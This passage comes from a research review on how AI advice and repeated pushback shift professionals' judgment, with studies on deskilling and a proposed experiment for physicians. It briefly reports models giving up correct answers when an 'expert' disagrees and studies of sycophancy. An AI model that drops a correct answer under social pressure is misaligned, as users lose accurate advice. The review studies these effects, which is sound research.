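People may also become more likely to agree with an AI they consult regularly. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants discussed possible misinformation with an AI over a month, and their measured rate of agreement with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5%. The rise could reflect growing deference, or participants learning that the AI was usually right.

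*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides data that come closer to repeated argument. In 2025, 770 Italian adults each had four weekly conversations with the same model about the same topic, and the interface encouraged them to challenge what the model wrote. Every conversation had ten turns, so longer conversations can't explain any change from week to week. However, 2,644 people had registered, and those who completed all four conversations may differ from those who didn't.

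Studies that follow professionals over time have mostly measured outcomes other than a model's influence on their judgment. *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026) collected daily ratings of a clinical assistant from 28 physicians over five days. Among the ten who rated it every day, ratings of how much it saved time or supported their decisions showed no significant trend. These ratings don't show whether the assistant changed the physicians' judgment.

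Some clinicians in Nairobi already face frequent pushback from a model. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a system at Penda Health clinics that comments on clinicians' decisions during routine visits. After a red alert, the clinician must review the case before continuing. But the alerts depend on what the clinician has written, so those who make more errors will also get more alerts. Comparing clinicians who received many alerts with those who received few would therefore not isolate the effect of repetition.

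The most direct sign of drift among professionals comes from a case study by Kwong and colleagues, which Vicente and Matute (2026) describe in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. A group of clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeated exposure to a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians intuitively guessed the model's criteria and adopted them. A single case can't show how often this happens.

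### After the model is gone

People can keep making an AI's errors after its advice stops. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked participants to look for an invented disease in pictures of tissue. The diagnosis depended only on whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI suggested a diagnosis for each of 60 pictures and was wrong about ten, all of which had a 40/60 split of dark and light cells.

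In an experiment with 199 people, those advised by the AI misjudged 35% of the ten pictures, compared with 6% for people working alone. When the advice stopped, the first group's error rate on pictures of this kind fell to 18%, still well above the other group's 5%. The first group was also more likely to classify new pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells in the direction of the AI's error. In a further experiment, the error rate fell only from 37% to 33% when the advice stopped.

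Practising alone first did not protect participants from the AI's influence. Another group in the further experiment misjudged only 7% of the 40/60 pictures while working alone, but 37% once the AI began advising them. About four in five participants in that experiment noticed that the AI made mistakes, so noticing them was not enough to prevent the harm.

Participants were students and online volunteers who had just learned the task, and they went on to work without the AI in the same session. The experiments therefore show that errors persist for minutes after the advice stops, but they don't test whether errors persist for weeks. In Vicente and Matute's 2026 experiments, warning people about AI errors reduced the number of errors they carried over, but people who were warned still made more errors than people who had never used the AI.

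The evidence on whether influence lasts for months comes from experiments on beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo. The conversations had three rounds and averaged 8.4 minutes, according to Neuroscience News. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later.

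Later experiments on other topics found that the effect faded more. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36–42% of the effect remained after one month. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot presented social media positively, and 60% of its effect remained after three weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again after five to ten months. By then, the models' effect on policy opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. How long conformity to human groups lasts varies as widely, from days for ratings of faces to a year for judgments of the moving light.

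The subject matter may explain some of the difference. A conspiracy theory makes factual claims, and someone who has learned why a claim is false may remember the reason. An opinion on a policy depends more on values and on whatever arguments the person heard last. If so, a physician would retain a model's explanation of a blood test longer than a general leaning towards a diagnosis of pneumonia.

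The fading of a model's influence is also less of a safeguard when people act on a judgment immediately. A physician who gives up her diagnosis of embolism at noon may send the patient home an hour later. If she returns to her earlier thinking by the end of the week, only later patients will benefit.

### A retained belief or a lost skill

A professional may do worse without the model because she still believes something false it taught her, or because she has stopped practising a skill she used to have. Her errors help to show which. A false belief produces errors in the same direction as the model's and leaves other cases unaffected, while a lost skill can cause errors even on cases the model always got right. Vicente and Matute's participants had not lost the skill of comparing colours. After the AI stopped, they kept misjudging the kind of picture it had got wrong but made very few errors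 on the other clear-cut ones.

People can also gain a correct belief without learning to judge claims themselves. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, participants judged claims better while the AI was helping them but showed no lasting improvement in spotting misinformation on their own.

The main evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to mark suspected growths on the screen. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the share of examinations that found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). That is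 a large drop, but the two periods may have differed in other ways, such as which patients came in.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The table shows the share of examinations that found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

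| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI than before it. The results do not rule out a modest loss of skill, but they make a loss as large as the Polish estimate unlikely for these endoscopists.

Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain the difference. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI in other examinations when they did worse without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians also may never have come to depend on AI, since it made no measurable difference to them even while they were using it. The less experienced group did benefit from AI, but they also gained about 17 months of practice between the first and last phases,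 which could hide a loss.

Training with AI may even improve later performance. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that endoscopists who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who had trained without it, though the study compared only six people.

These systems help endoscopists notice things, while a language model can also generate alternatives. A physician who asks a model for possible diagnoses before considering any herself gets less practice at coming up with them, and the colonoscopy studies can't show whether she would lose that ability. If she did, she could still write down an initial assessment and defend it against the model, but it would be worse than the ones she used to make.

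## A test of whether professionals keep their first assessment

This is a proposed test of how professionals respond to repeated pushback from a language model. Nobody seems to have run it in this form, although most of its parts come from earlier experiments.

Jones, Wong and colleagues came closest to this test in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). They asked students and online workers to answer 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, logic and probability, and to rate their confidence in each answer. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, and answered again. In the last conversation of one experiment, the adviser argued against the correct answer that the participant had been most confident about. The model still persuaded 42% of those who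 could talk with it. But the participants were not professionals, they could end the conversation early, and nobody asked them again weeks later.

### The procedure

Each physician diagnoses eight written cases whose true diagnosis is known. For each case, she goes through five steps:

1. She reads the case and records a diagnosis, her main reasons and her confidence from 0 to 100.
2. She opens a chat, where the first message disputes her diagnosis, agrees with it or asks her to look at the case again.
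3. She replies, then records her diagnosis and confidence again. This repeats for one to five rounds, a number that the software draws at random beforehand.
4. The chat closes, and she gives a final diagnosis on a form that neither her employer nor her colleagues will see.
5. Four weeks later, she diagnoses the same patient again without the model, along with a new patient who has similar symptoms.

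In the invented case from earlier, she would write "pulmonary embolism", note the sudden breathlessness and rate her confidence at 80. The model would argue for pneumonia. If she agreed in the second of five rounds, the model would keep arguing for pneumonia in the other three, so that everyone assigned five rounds received five messages.

Her answers after each round show when she changed her mind. She gives her private and delayed answers only after the last round, so researchers randomize the number of rounds and compare the groups to learn whether more pushback has a more lasting effect.

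The new patient in step 5 tests whether the model has changed how she judges similar cases. Carro, Mester and colleagues used a similar check in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Their participants judged a claim about an unfamiliar technology, read two models debating it, and in some versions then judged a different claim about the same technology. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this difference could easily be due to chance, so it is unclear whether the debate's effect carried over to the new claim.

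The cases should be hard enough that many first diagnoses are wrong, but not so hard that physicians are guessing. When Jones and colleagues combined their four experiments, the model was more persuasive when it argued for the truth than when it argued against it, by about 17 percentage points when people had been 90% confident in their first answer but only about one point when they had been 50% confident. Physicians who are guessing have little knowledge to test an argument against, so even skilled ones may seem unable to tell good arguments from bad.

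Researchers could build on existing software. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes a tool that embeds a conversation with a language model in an online survey, fixes the number of rounds, and passes along each participant's assigned condition.

### What each random assignment isolates

| Random assignment | What differs | What the difference shows |
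|---|---|---|
| Neutral request or pushback | The message asks for another look, or disputes the diagnosis | The effect of disagreement, apart from a second look |
| Correct or incorrect pushback | The model argues for the true diagnosis or a false one | Whether the physician responds to the merits |
| Bare disagreement or reasons | The model names another diagnosis, or also argues for it | What the arguments add |
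| AI or human label | The same message comes from "a language model" or "another physician" | The effect of the supposed source |

People change their answers even without pushback. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, participants received no advice but listed alternatives to their first diagnosis. They gave a different final diagnosis in 17% of cases, and were as likely to abandon a right answer as to correct a wrong one. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians who saw an AI's reading of ear images changed 46 correct diagnoses to incorrect ones, but the AI had agreed with the correct diagnosis in 33 of those cases. A researcher who compared only the answers before and after would have wrongly attributed all 46 changes to the AI's advice.

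The neutral request should ask only for another look, because a request to look for contrary findings already suggests that the diagnosis may be wrong. In *Think Twice*, Mamede, Hautz and colleagues had 167 physicians diagnose difficult cases quickly and then return to each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores rose from 0.21 to 0.23 among physicians who got no further instructions, from 0.24 to 0.31 among those who had to list findings in favour of their diagnosis, and from 0.22 to 0.26 among those who had to list findings against it. The final scores did not differ significantly between groups.

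Physicians in the neutral group should also get as many requests to look again as the others get objections. By the fifth request, they may suspect an error and revise more than they would after one request. That would make the measured effect of pushback too small, which is safer than making it too large.

The second assignment can't be random when a case has only two possible diagnoses, because the physician's first answer determines whether an objection to it is correct. Researchers can instead flip a coin before she answers to choose which diagnosis the model will defend. The model will then sometimes agree with her, which helps measure how agreement affects her confidence. But the physicians who receive correct pushback will still be the ones who started out wrong, and they may have been less sure of themselves.

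Cases with three plausible diagnoses allow a fairer comparison. Suppose the patient has an inflamed heart lining and the physician diagnoses an embolism. The coin can decide whether the model argues for the correct diagnosis or for pneumonia. Physicians in both groups start from the same kind of error, so any difference between them must come from what the model argued. Physicians who start out right can receive only incorrect pushback, and researchers can compare them with physicians who also started out right but got the neutral request.

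To learn what reasons add, researchers should have the model disagree without reasons in some cases and with reasons in others. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* instead showed physicians a model's answer first and its reasoning afterwards. The reasoning did not reduce the effect of biased answers, but it may have come too late, because the physicians had already seen the answer on its own. Jones and colleagues used separate groups, and a one-line hint from the model persuaded 17% of participants, while a conversation persuaded 42%. Part of that gap may come from the back-and-forth itself, so when the model in the proposed test disagrees without reasons, it should restate its disagreement in every round.

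The effect of the label is the hardest to isolate. In another of their experiments, Jones and colleagues compared a model with human advisers and told participants only that they were talking to "an advisor". Participants agreed with the model 83% of the time and with the humans 65% of the time. But the model's messages were about four times as long, and 94% of the participants who talked to it recognised it as an AI. Physicians may likewise doubt that a colleague typed five polished paragraphs.

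The proposed test therefore uses the same short opening message under both labels and compares the physicians' answers after the first round. The conversations diverge from the second round on, so later differences could come from the text as well as the label. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) cites a study in which people generally rated the same arguments as less persuasive when they carried an AI label. But Cheng and colleagues found that an AI label lowered trust without weakening a reply's influence, so the result for physicians is hard to predict.

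### Controls from a study of language models

In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) tested models rather than people, but their control conditions are worth adapting. They first had a model answer a yes-or-no question from an excerpt of a medical abstract, a scientific abstract or a contract. They then asked it in several ways to reconsider, each time starting from the same first answer.

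| Condition | What the model read | Version for physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral reflection | A request to reconsider, using the excerpt | A request to look at the case again |
| Anonymous disagreement | Another assistant gave the opposite answer | An unnamed source gives another diagnosis |
| Expert disagreement | The other assistant specialises in the field | The source is a specialist |
| Low expertise | The other assistant has no special expertise | The source has no medical training |
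| Neutral detail | The other assistant answered earlier that day | A detail that says nothing about quality |
| Agreement | The source gave the same answer as the model | The source supports the diagnosis |
| Identical argument | Both kinds of source gave the same two-sentence reason | The same message appears under each label |

The first three conditions separate the model's ordinary inconsistency from the effects of disagreement and claimed expertise. GPT-4o mini changed 2.8% of its correct answers after the neutral request, 10.0% when an anonymous assistant disagreed and 16.9% when the assistant was described as specialised. Disagreement therefore added 7.2 percentage points, and the word "specialised" added another 6.9.

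The neutral detail helps rule out the simpler explanation that any extra sentence about the source changes the answer. The agreement condition helps show whether a label makes someone follow the source more in general. A physician who defers to specialists should change her diagnosis more often when a specialist disagrees, and keep it more often when one agrees.

Tang and Lin also added filler to the shorter prompts so that all conditions had about the same length. The filler consisted of instructions, such as advice to take a moment to consider the excerpt, so prompts with more filler also gave more encouragement to think. Researchers working with physicians should avoid this problem. Tang and Lin's cleanest test dropped the filler and gave an identical argument under both labels. The expert label then raised the share of changed answers by 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points in three models, and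 by an average of 2.0 points in four newer ones.

Researchers can restart a model from the same first answer as often as they like, but a physician remembers the last conversation. Each physician should therefore see each case in only one condition, and the conditions should rotate across physicians so that every case appears equally often in each condition.

### Four outcomes

The first outcome is retention:

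retention after round k = cases in which the answer after round k matches the initial answer / all cases in that condition

Revision is 1 − retention. When a case has three or more possible answers, researchers should also record which new answer the physician chose. In the ear study, clinicians rejected the AI's diagnosis 104 times, and in 14 of those cases they chose a diagnosis that neither they nor the AI had given at first.

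Retention can fall with each round even if later objections are no more effective than the first. For example, if retention is 90% after one round, 81% after two and 73% after three, then about a tenth of the physicians who still held their first diagnosis gave it up in each round. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) follows models in a similar way, leaving out conversations in which the model endorsed the user's answer at the start.

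The second outcome removes changes that a second look would have produced anyway:

excess revision = revision under pushback − revision after the neutral request

Jones and colleagues estimated such changes from people's confidence. They assumed that someone who was completely unsure would switch half the time by chance, and someone who was certain would never switch. These assumptions gave a baseline of 40% for the questions people were least sure about and roughly 3% for those they were most sure about. A neutral group is better because it measures the rate directly.

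The third outcome shows whether physicians change their minds when they should:

discrimination = revision under correct pushback − revision under incorrect pushback

With two possible answers, discrimination equals relative AI reliance plus relative self-reliance, minus 100%. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, the two measures added up to about 129%, so discrimination was about 29 points.

A source can be more persuasive without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. When Jones and colleagues' participants faced a final objection from a model, they gave way 78% of the time if the objection was right and 63% if it was wrong, a difference of 15 percentage points. With human advisers, the figures were 65% and 33%, a difference of 32 points. The gap between these two differences could be due to chance, but the human advisers were clearly less persuasive when they were wrong.

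The last outcome is the share of changes that survive:

surviving share = changes still present in the later answer / changes present after the last round

Researchers calculate this measure separately for the private and delayed answers to distinguish compliance from acceptance. Some changes will disappear by chance, so they compare the results with those of physicians who changed their answers after a neutral request.

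The delayed share is uncertain if some participants don't come back. Even in Batista and Griffiths' number game, which took a single session, 9.5% of participants gave no final guess. Suppose 40 physicians change a diagnosis, 30 of them return after four weeks, and 18 of those 30 (60%) still give the changed answer. Among all 40, the share would be 45% if the ten missing physicians had all gone back to their first diagnosis, and 70% if none had. Researchers should publish that range along with the 60%.

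### Equal retention, different judgment

In this invented example, physicians at two hospitals face pushback on 200 cases each, and every case has two possible diagnoses. At both hospitals, half of the first diagnoses are wrong. Physicians at both hospitals change 10% of their answers after a neutral request to reconsider.

| Invented results | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses changed after correct pushback | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
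| Right diagnoses changed after incorrect pushback | 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Retention | 70% | 70% |
| Excess revision | 20 points | 20 points |
| Discrimination | 40 points | 0 points |
| Right final answers, out of 200 | 140 | 100 |

The physicians at the two hospitals kept their first assessment equally often, so they are equally independent by that measure alone. But those at hospital A mostly gave way when the model was right, while those at hospital B gave way in 30% of cases whether it was right or wrong. Pushback raised accuracy from 50% to 70% at hospital A and left it unchanged at hospital B.

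Average accuracy can stay the same even when many people change their answers. In one of Carro and colleagues' experiments, people judged a claim after a single model had argued for an assigned answer, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. People could have ignored the model, or many could have deferred to it whether or not it was right. Measuring both discrimination and retention would show which happened.

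The neutral group also provides a baseline for discrimination. Suppose the 10% who changed their assessment after a neutral request were 14% of the physicians who were wrong and 6% of those who were right. Discrimination would then be eight points without any help from the model. The model's pushback would have raised it to 40 points at hospital A and reduced it to zero at hospital B.

Even good discrimination may not be enough to make constant disagreement useful. Tang and Lin show that when every answer meets an objection, and there are two possible answers, accuracy rises only if

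revision rate of wrong answers / revision rate of right answers > a / (1 − a)

where a is the share of first answers that were right. Physicians at hospital A changed wrong answers five times as often as right ones. If 80% of their first diagnoses had been right, the threshold would be four, and accuracy would have risen from 80% to 82%. If 90% had been right, the threshold would be nine, and accuracy would have fallen to 86%.

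All five models in Tang and Lin's main experiment lost 1.9 to 16.1 points of accuracy when an expert disagreed, although each changed wrong answers more readily than right ones. A model that disputes a physician's diagnosis mainly when it has good grounds would face a less demanding threshold.

### What could distort the results

Deutsch and Gerard found that people become more committed to an answer once they record it, and writing down reasons may add to the effect. Physicians could therefore keep their first answer more often in the test than in a hospital where they write nothing first. To measure this, researchers can let some physicians go straight from the case to the chat. They can't calculate retention for that group, which has no first answers, but they can choose the model's diagnosis at random, as in the farming trial, and compare its influence on physicians who did and did not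 record a first answer.

Physicians may also guess the purpose, especially if a model contradicts them eight times in a row and a form asks after every message whether they have changed their minds. Some would then hold out to prove their independence. Several measures can reduce this risk:

- The model agrees with the physician in some cases.
- The invitation describes a study of feedback on diagnoses, which is true but doesn't mention resistance.
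- Some physicians answer only after the last round, to show whether the repeated questions matter.
- Each physician sees only one label, AI or human.
- At the end, researchers ask what she thought the study was about.

Physicians should not learn the true diagnoses between cases, because their trust in the model would then depend on how often it had been right. In Jones and colleagues' experiment with confident answers, participants who learned the right answer after each conversation later deferred 67% of the time to a model that had been right four times, and 21% of the time to one that had been wrong four times. Participants who did not learn the right answers deferred 38% and 48% of the time, respectively, a difference that could have been due to chance.

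Another mistake would be to treat every answer as independent. Some physicians are stubborn and others yielding, so eight answers from one physician contain less information than one answer from each of eight physicians. The design effect shows by how much:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of cases per physician and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same physician. Suppose 30 physicians see the AI label and 30 see the human label, with eight cases each, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4, so the 240 answers in each group give as much information as 100 independent answers. If physicians revise their assessments in around 30% of cases, the margin of error for the difference in revision rates between the two groups is about ±13 percentage points.

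This problem is smaller for assignments that vary from case to case, such as correct or incorrect pushback, because each physician appears in both groups. A physician's answers after successive rounds of one conversation are even more closely related than answers to different cases, and should never count as separate cases. Because some cases are harder than others, the analysis should also account for many answers concerning the same case, as Jones and colleagues and Tang and Lin both did for questions.

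These numbers limit how much one trial can test. Jones and colleagues' experiment had eight combinations of conditions and needed 420 participants to put between 39 and 61 in each. Few researchers could recruit that many physicians, so a first trial might compare only neutral requests with correct and incorrect pushback, and leave the labels to a later one.

The model may also fail to follow its instructions. In Jones and colleagues' study, models openly gave up their assigned position in 8.0% of conversations when defending a false answer, but in only one of 1,467 when defending a true one. Incorrect pushback was therefore weaker than correct pushback, which makes people look more discerning than they are. Concessions also rose from 0.8% of the first conversations in a session to 9.0% of the fifth. All five conversations with a participant stayed in the model's context, so clearing the context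 before each case might help.

Newer models may be better at keeping to an assigned position. GPT-5 conceded in none of its 702 conversations, whereas GPT-4.5 conceded in 4.6% of the conversations in which it defended false answers to the same questions. Clear rules help too. Carro and colleagues required each model to keep to one line of argument, because they expected models trained to be truthful to drift towards a shared position. However, instructions don't guarantee that a model will stay in its role. *Simulating Couple Conflict* (2026) describes two AI characters who quarrel so that therapists can practise. They kept to their assigned roles in 70.7% of turns when a controller directed the conversation, compared with 4.9% without one.

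Two people who don't know the physician's answers should therefore check whether the model held its position in each message. The main analysis should keep every conversation in its assigned group, and a second analysis should leave out those in which the model conceded. Dropping them from the main analysis would introduce a bias, because the model may have conceded to physicians who argued well, and the sample would lose some of its best judges.

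### When no answer is right

The analysts in the farming trial had to choose between yield per hectare and yield per operating cost, and neither was wrong. Researchers can still measure retention, excess revision and the surviving share for such a choice, but discrimination needs a different definition. Instead of correct and incorrect pushback, the model can give strong or weak reasons, assigned at random:

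discrimination by reasons = revision after strong reasons − revision after weak reasons

A strong reason to choose yield per operating cost would be that the cooperative's members are short of money, if the case file supports it. A weak reason of the same length might be that other organisations often use that measure. Specialists outside the trial would rate the reasons beforehand, and researchers would drop any that the specialists disagreed about. Each option needs both strong and weak reasons, so that a general preference for one doesn't look like sensitivity to reasons.

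If 40% of analysts switch after strong reasons and 35% after weak ones, they are mostly responding to the agent's disagreement itself. If only 10% switch after weak reasons, they are mostly responding to its arguments. Switching isn't an error in either case, because both options remain defensible. As with the physicians, researchers can add a group that records no first choice and works with an agent that favors a randomly chosen option.

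### Debriefing and safety

The test requires a model to argue for false diagnoses, and physicians could apply what they learn from it to real patients. They would need at least the safeguards that Jones and colleagues gave their participants. Jones and colleagues explained in the consent form that the study involved some deception and that a full explanation would follow. Afterwards, they told participants that the adviser had been a language model instructed to argue for specific answers, some of them wrong, and gave them every question with its correct answer.

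The delayed answer makes this harder because researchers must withhold the true diagnosis for four weeks. Participants in Glickman and Sharot's study and in Vicente and Matute's absorbed an AI's errors within one session, and people can remember a claim after forgetting that it came from a poor source. Researchers should therefore allow the model's incorrect pushback to draw only on the facts of the written case. For example, the model could give too much weight to the patient's mild fever, but it could not invent a study or misstate a drug dose. If it did either, the researchers would correct the statement before the physician left the session and exclude that case from the delayed test.

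Physicians who drop out should also get the full explanation, since they may have accepted a false argument too. The explanation should go through each case and show where the model's reasoning failed. A few questions afterwards would show whether the correction worked, and anyone who still held a false belief would get a further explanation.

Labeling a model's message as human-written deceives participants. Researchers could avoid this by having physicians write some of the arguments, but the two sources would then differ in wording as well as label, as they did in Jones and colleagues' experiment. If the label matters enough to justify the deception, researchers should state in the consent form that participants may receive inaccurate information about who wrote a message.

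A low score could also damage a physician's career. A hospital might want to know which of its staff give way to incorrect pushback, but eight cases are far too few to judge an individual. Participants need to know that their private answers will stay private, so researchers should store the answers without names, refuse to give employers individual scores, and explain both protections before the test begins.

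## Ways of working that protect the first assessment

A physician who wants to keep a sound diagnosis can adjust when she consults the model, what it shows her, and what she checks elsewhere. Any of these adjustments might prevent harmful reversals just by making her harder to persuade, in which case she would also keep more of her wrong diagnoses. A good adjustment helps her tell the model's correct advice from its incorrect advice, so that she changes her diagnosis more often when the model is right than when it is wrong.

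### Answering before the model does

The simplest measure is for the physician to write down a diagnosis before reading the model's, as she did in the invented embolism case.

Everett and colleagues compared the two orders in a randomised trial with 70 US physicians, who diagnosed up to six written cases in an hour using a customised version of GPT-4. One group of 27 read the model's analysis before answering. The other 43 answered using ordinary reference works, pasted the case and their answers into the chat, and then kept or revised those answers. The model also compared its diagnoses with the physician's and listed objections to each.

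Scores averaged 75% without AI, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when it gave the first. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

That is only weak evidence against answering first. The model scored 87% by itself, so physicians who relied on it heavily would usually gain, and the study included no planted errors to test what happened when it was wrong. Physicians who had already answered were also still willing to change their answers. The second opinion raised their score for the diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

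The order affected the model too. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of a physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had read them, and 3% of the time when it had not. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. As in Lopez and colleagues' experiment, telling the model to analyse the case independently did not prevent this. The physician can avoid this by keeping her diagnosis in her own notes and giving the model only the facts of the case. The trial didn't test that approach, so its results may understate the value of an independent second opinion.

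Answering before the AI took physicians little extra time. They averaged 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 when the AI went first, and the gap grew to 92 seconds after the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, recommend answering before seeing an AI's suggestion. They asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from 12 photographs each. Some answered first, while others saw the suggestion with the photograph and then reconsidered with the suggestion hidden. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Some physicians also read a language model's explanation of the AI's diagnosis.

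Final accuracy did not differ by order. But among physicians who read the language model's explanations, the share classed as "deferential" was 19 percentage points higher when the AI came first. The researchers classed physicians as deferential if they were right only in cases the AI also got right.

This is a crude measure of deference. Working alone, the physicians named the right condition first in only 11.5% of cases. Each saw an average of 2.5 cases that the AI got wrong, so a physician who ignored the AI would still have missed all of them about 74% of the time (0.885^2.5). The physicians' low accuracy also weakens the study's finding that wrong suggestions hardly reduced it, because it had little room to fall.

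Random assignment makes the comparison between the two orders fairer than the label itself. However, each of the eight combinations of order and explanation had about 19 of the 153 physicians, so a 19-point difference amounts to about four people. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department of biomedical informatics at Columbia, quotes Xu as saying that explanations shown first "produced particularly strong deference", but four people are too few to support such a firm claim.

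In both trials, order made no reliable difference to overall accuracy, and their other results are compatible. If physicians follow an AI more when it goes first, they will score higher when it is usually right, as Everett and colleagues' model was, but they will also make more errors in the cases it gets wrong, which is Xu and colleagues' concern. Neither trial shows that having physicians answer first improves discrimination. Answering first may also make people somewhat more stubborn, as it did in Deutsch and Gerard's line task.

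Other evidence suggests that answering first could sometimes do more harm than good. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved physicians' accuracy if they came before the physicians had formed a hypothesis, but helped little afterwards. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics in which a classifier could not reliably tell the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. The paper presents this as strong evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. But a physician could follow the chatbot on each patient and still write notes that, taken together, resemble those of other physicians.

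### Warnings and confidence signals

A warning can help a physician decide which recommendations to examine closely. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in three of the recommendations. As warnings, one group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour. Each rating was the average of scores from three other language models.

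Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benchmark figure was the same for every case, so it could change how willing they were to follow the model in general but couldn't help them decide which recommendations to doubt. The traffic light could distinguish good recommendations from bad ones, but the trial tested both warnings together, so the results don't show which of them helped.

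The 7.6-point gain also combines cases with wrong advice and cases with correct advice. Physicians could gain that much by distrusting all advice more, without getting better at telling wrong advice from correct advice. Suppose they are right in 75% of cases when they ignore the model. Each time they stop following wrong advice, their accuracy on that case rises by 75 points on average, and each time they stop following correct advice, it falls by 25. The table compares two hypothetical effects of a warning, in percentage points of accuracy.

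| Invented effect of the warning | Cases with wrong advice | Cases with correct advice | Average if half the advice is wrong | Average if a tenth is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians follow all advice 30 points less often | +22.5 | −7.5 | +7.5 | −4.5 |
| Physicians follow only wrong advice 20 points less often | +15 | 0 | +7.5 | +1.5 |

The two effects look identical when half the advice is wrong, as in the trial. If the model were right nine times in ten, the first effect would do harm. Separate results for flawed and sound recommendations are needed to tell which effect better describes what happened.

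A confidence signal can also be harmful when it is wrong, because a green light on a bad recommendation could stop a physician from checking it. Similarly, in Chanda and colleagues' study, citations that seemed supportive made physicians more likely to accept wrong answers.

### A second model as critic

The traffic light also comes closest to testing the use of other models as critics. This practice is already common among professionals. In the survey *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 39.1% of software practitioners used another tool or agent to check an agent's work, though this doesn't show that such checking is effective.

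A critic is useful to the extent that its errors differ from those of the model it checks. In a hypothetical set of 100 cases with two possible diagnoses each, the model and its critic are each wrong ten times. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be wrong on about one case, and the critic will dispute the model's other nine or so errors. If they share eight errors because they learned from similar text, the critic will dispute only two. Either way, it will also dispute an equal number of correct answers, so the physician still has to decide which model to believe.

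Planted errors may make critics look better than they are, because the other models might never have made those errors. A physician can at least avoid adding her own bias by giving the critic the case and both diagnoses without revealing who proposed which. Kim and Khashabi's side-by-side comparisons suggest this would help.

### Showing the choices an agent made

An analyst can't defend her own view on a choice she doesn't know the agent has made. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026) describes two novices who got opposite trends because ChatGPT had averaged the values for each year in one session and added them up in the other. Nothing in either chart would have prompted them to ask how the values had been combined.

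In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), from the University of Toronto and Google DeepMind, built and tested a side chat called Sidecar. While an agent is still working, Sidecar reads its work and lists decisions the user's prompt left open, along with ideas to explore. Sixteen people at a large technology company each did two tasks, one with Sidecar and one without. Half built small web applications and half made short videos.

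Participants using Sidecar reported considering more alternatives they would not have thought of alone and feeling more involved in the agent's work. Six noticed unwanted decisions before the agent had finished. One saw what kind of game the agent was building, realised they wanted something else and stepped in. Without Sidecar, the same participant understood what the agent was doing only after seeing the finished screen.

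The main drawback was the added effort. The median rating of mental demand doubled from 2.5 to 5 on a seven-point scale, although the waits were about as long as before. Some suggestions came too far ahead of what people were thinking about, or concerned details they had chosen to leave to the agent. One designer was shown notes about an algorithm but would have preferred to know where the agent got its spacing and fonts. Pu and colleagues did not measure whether people made better decisions, so the study shows that people were more aware, but not that they were better at telling good choices from bad ones.

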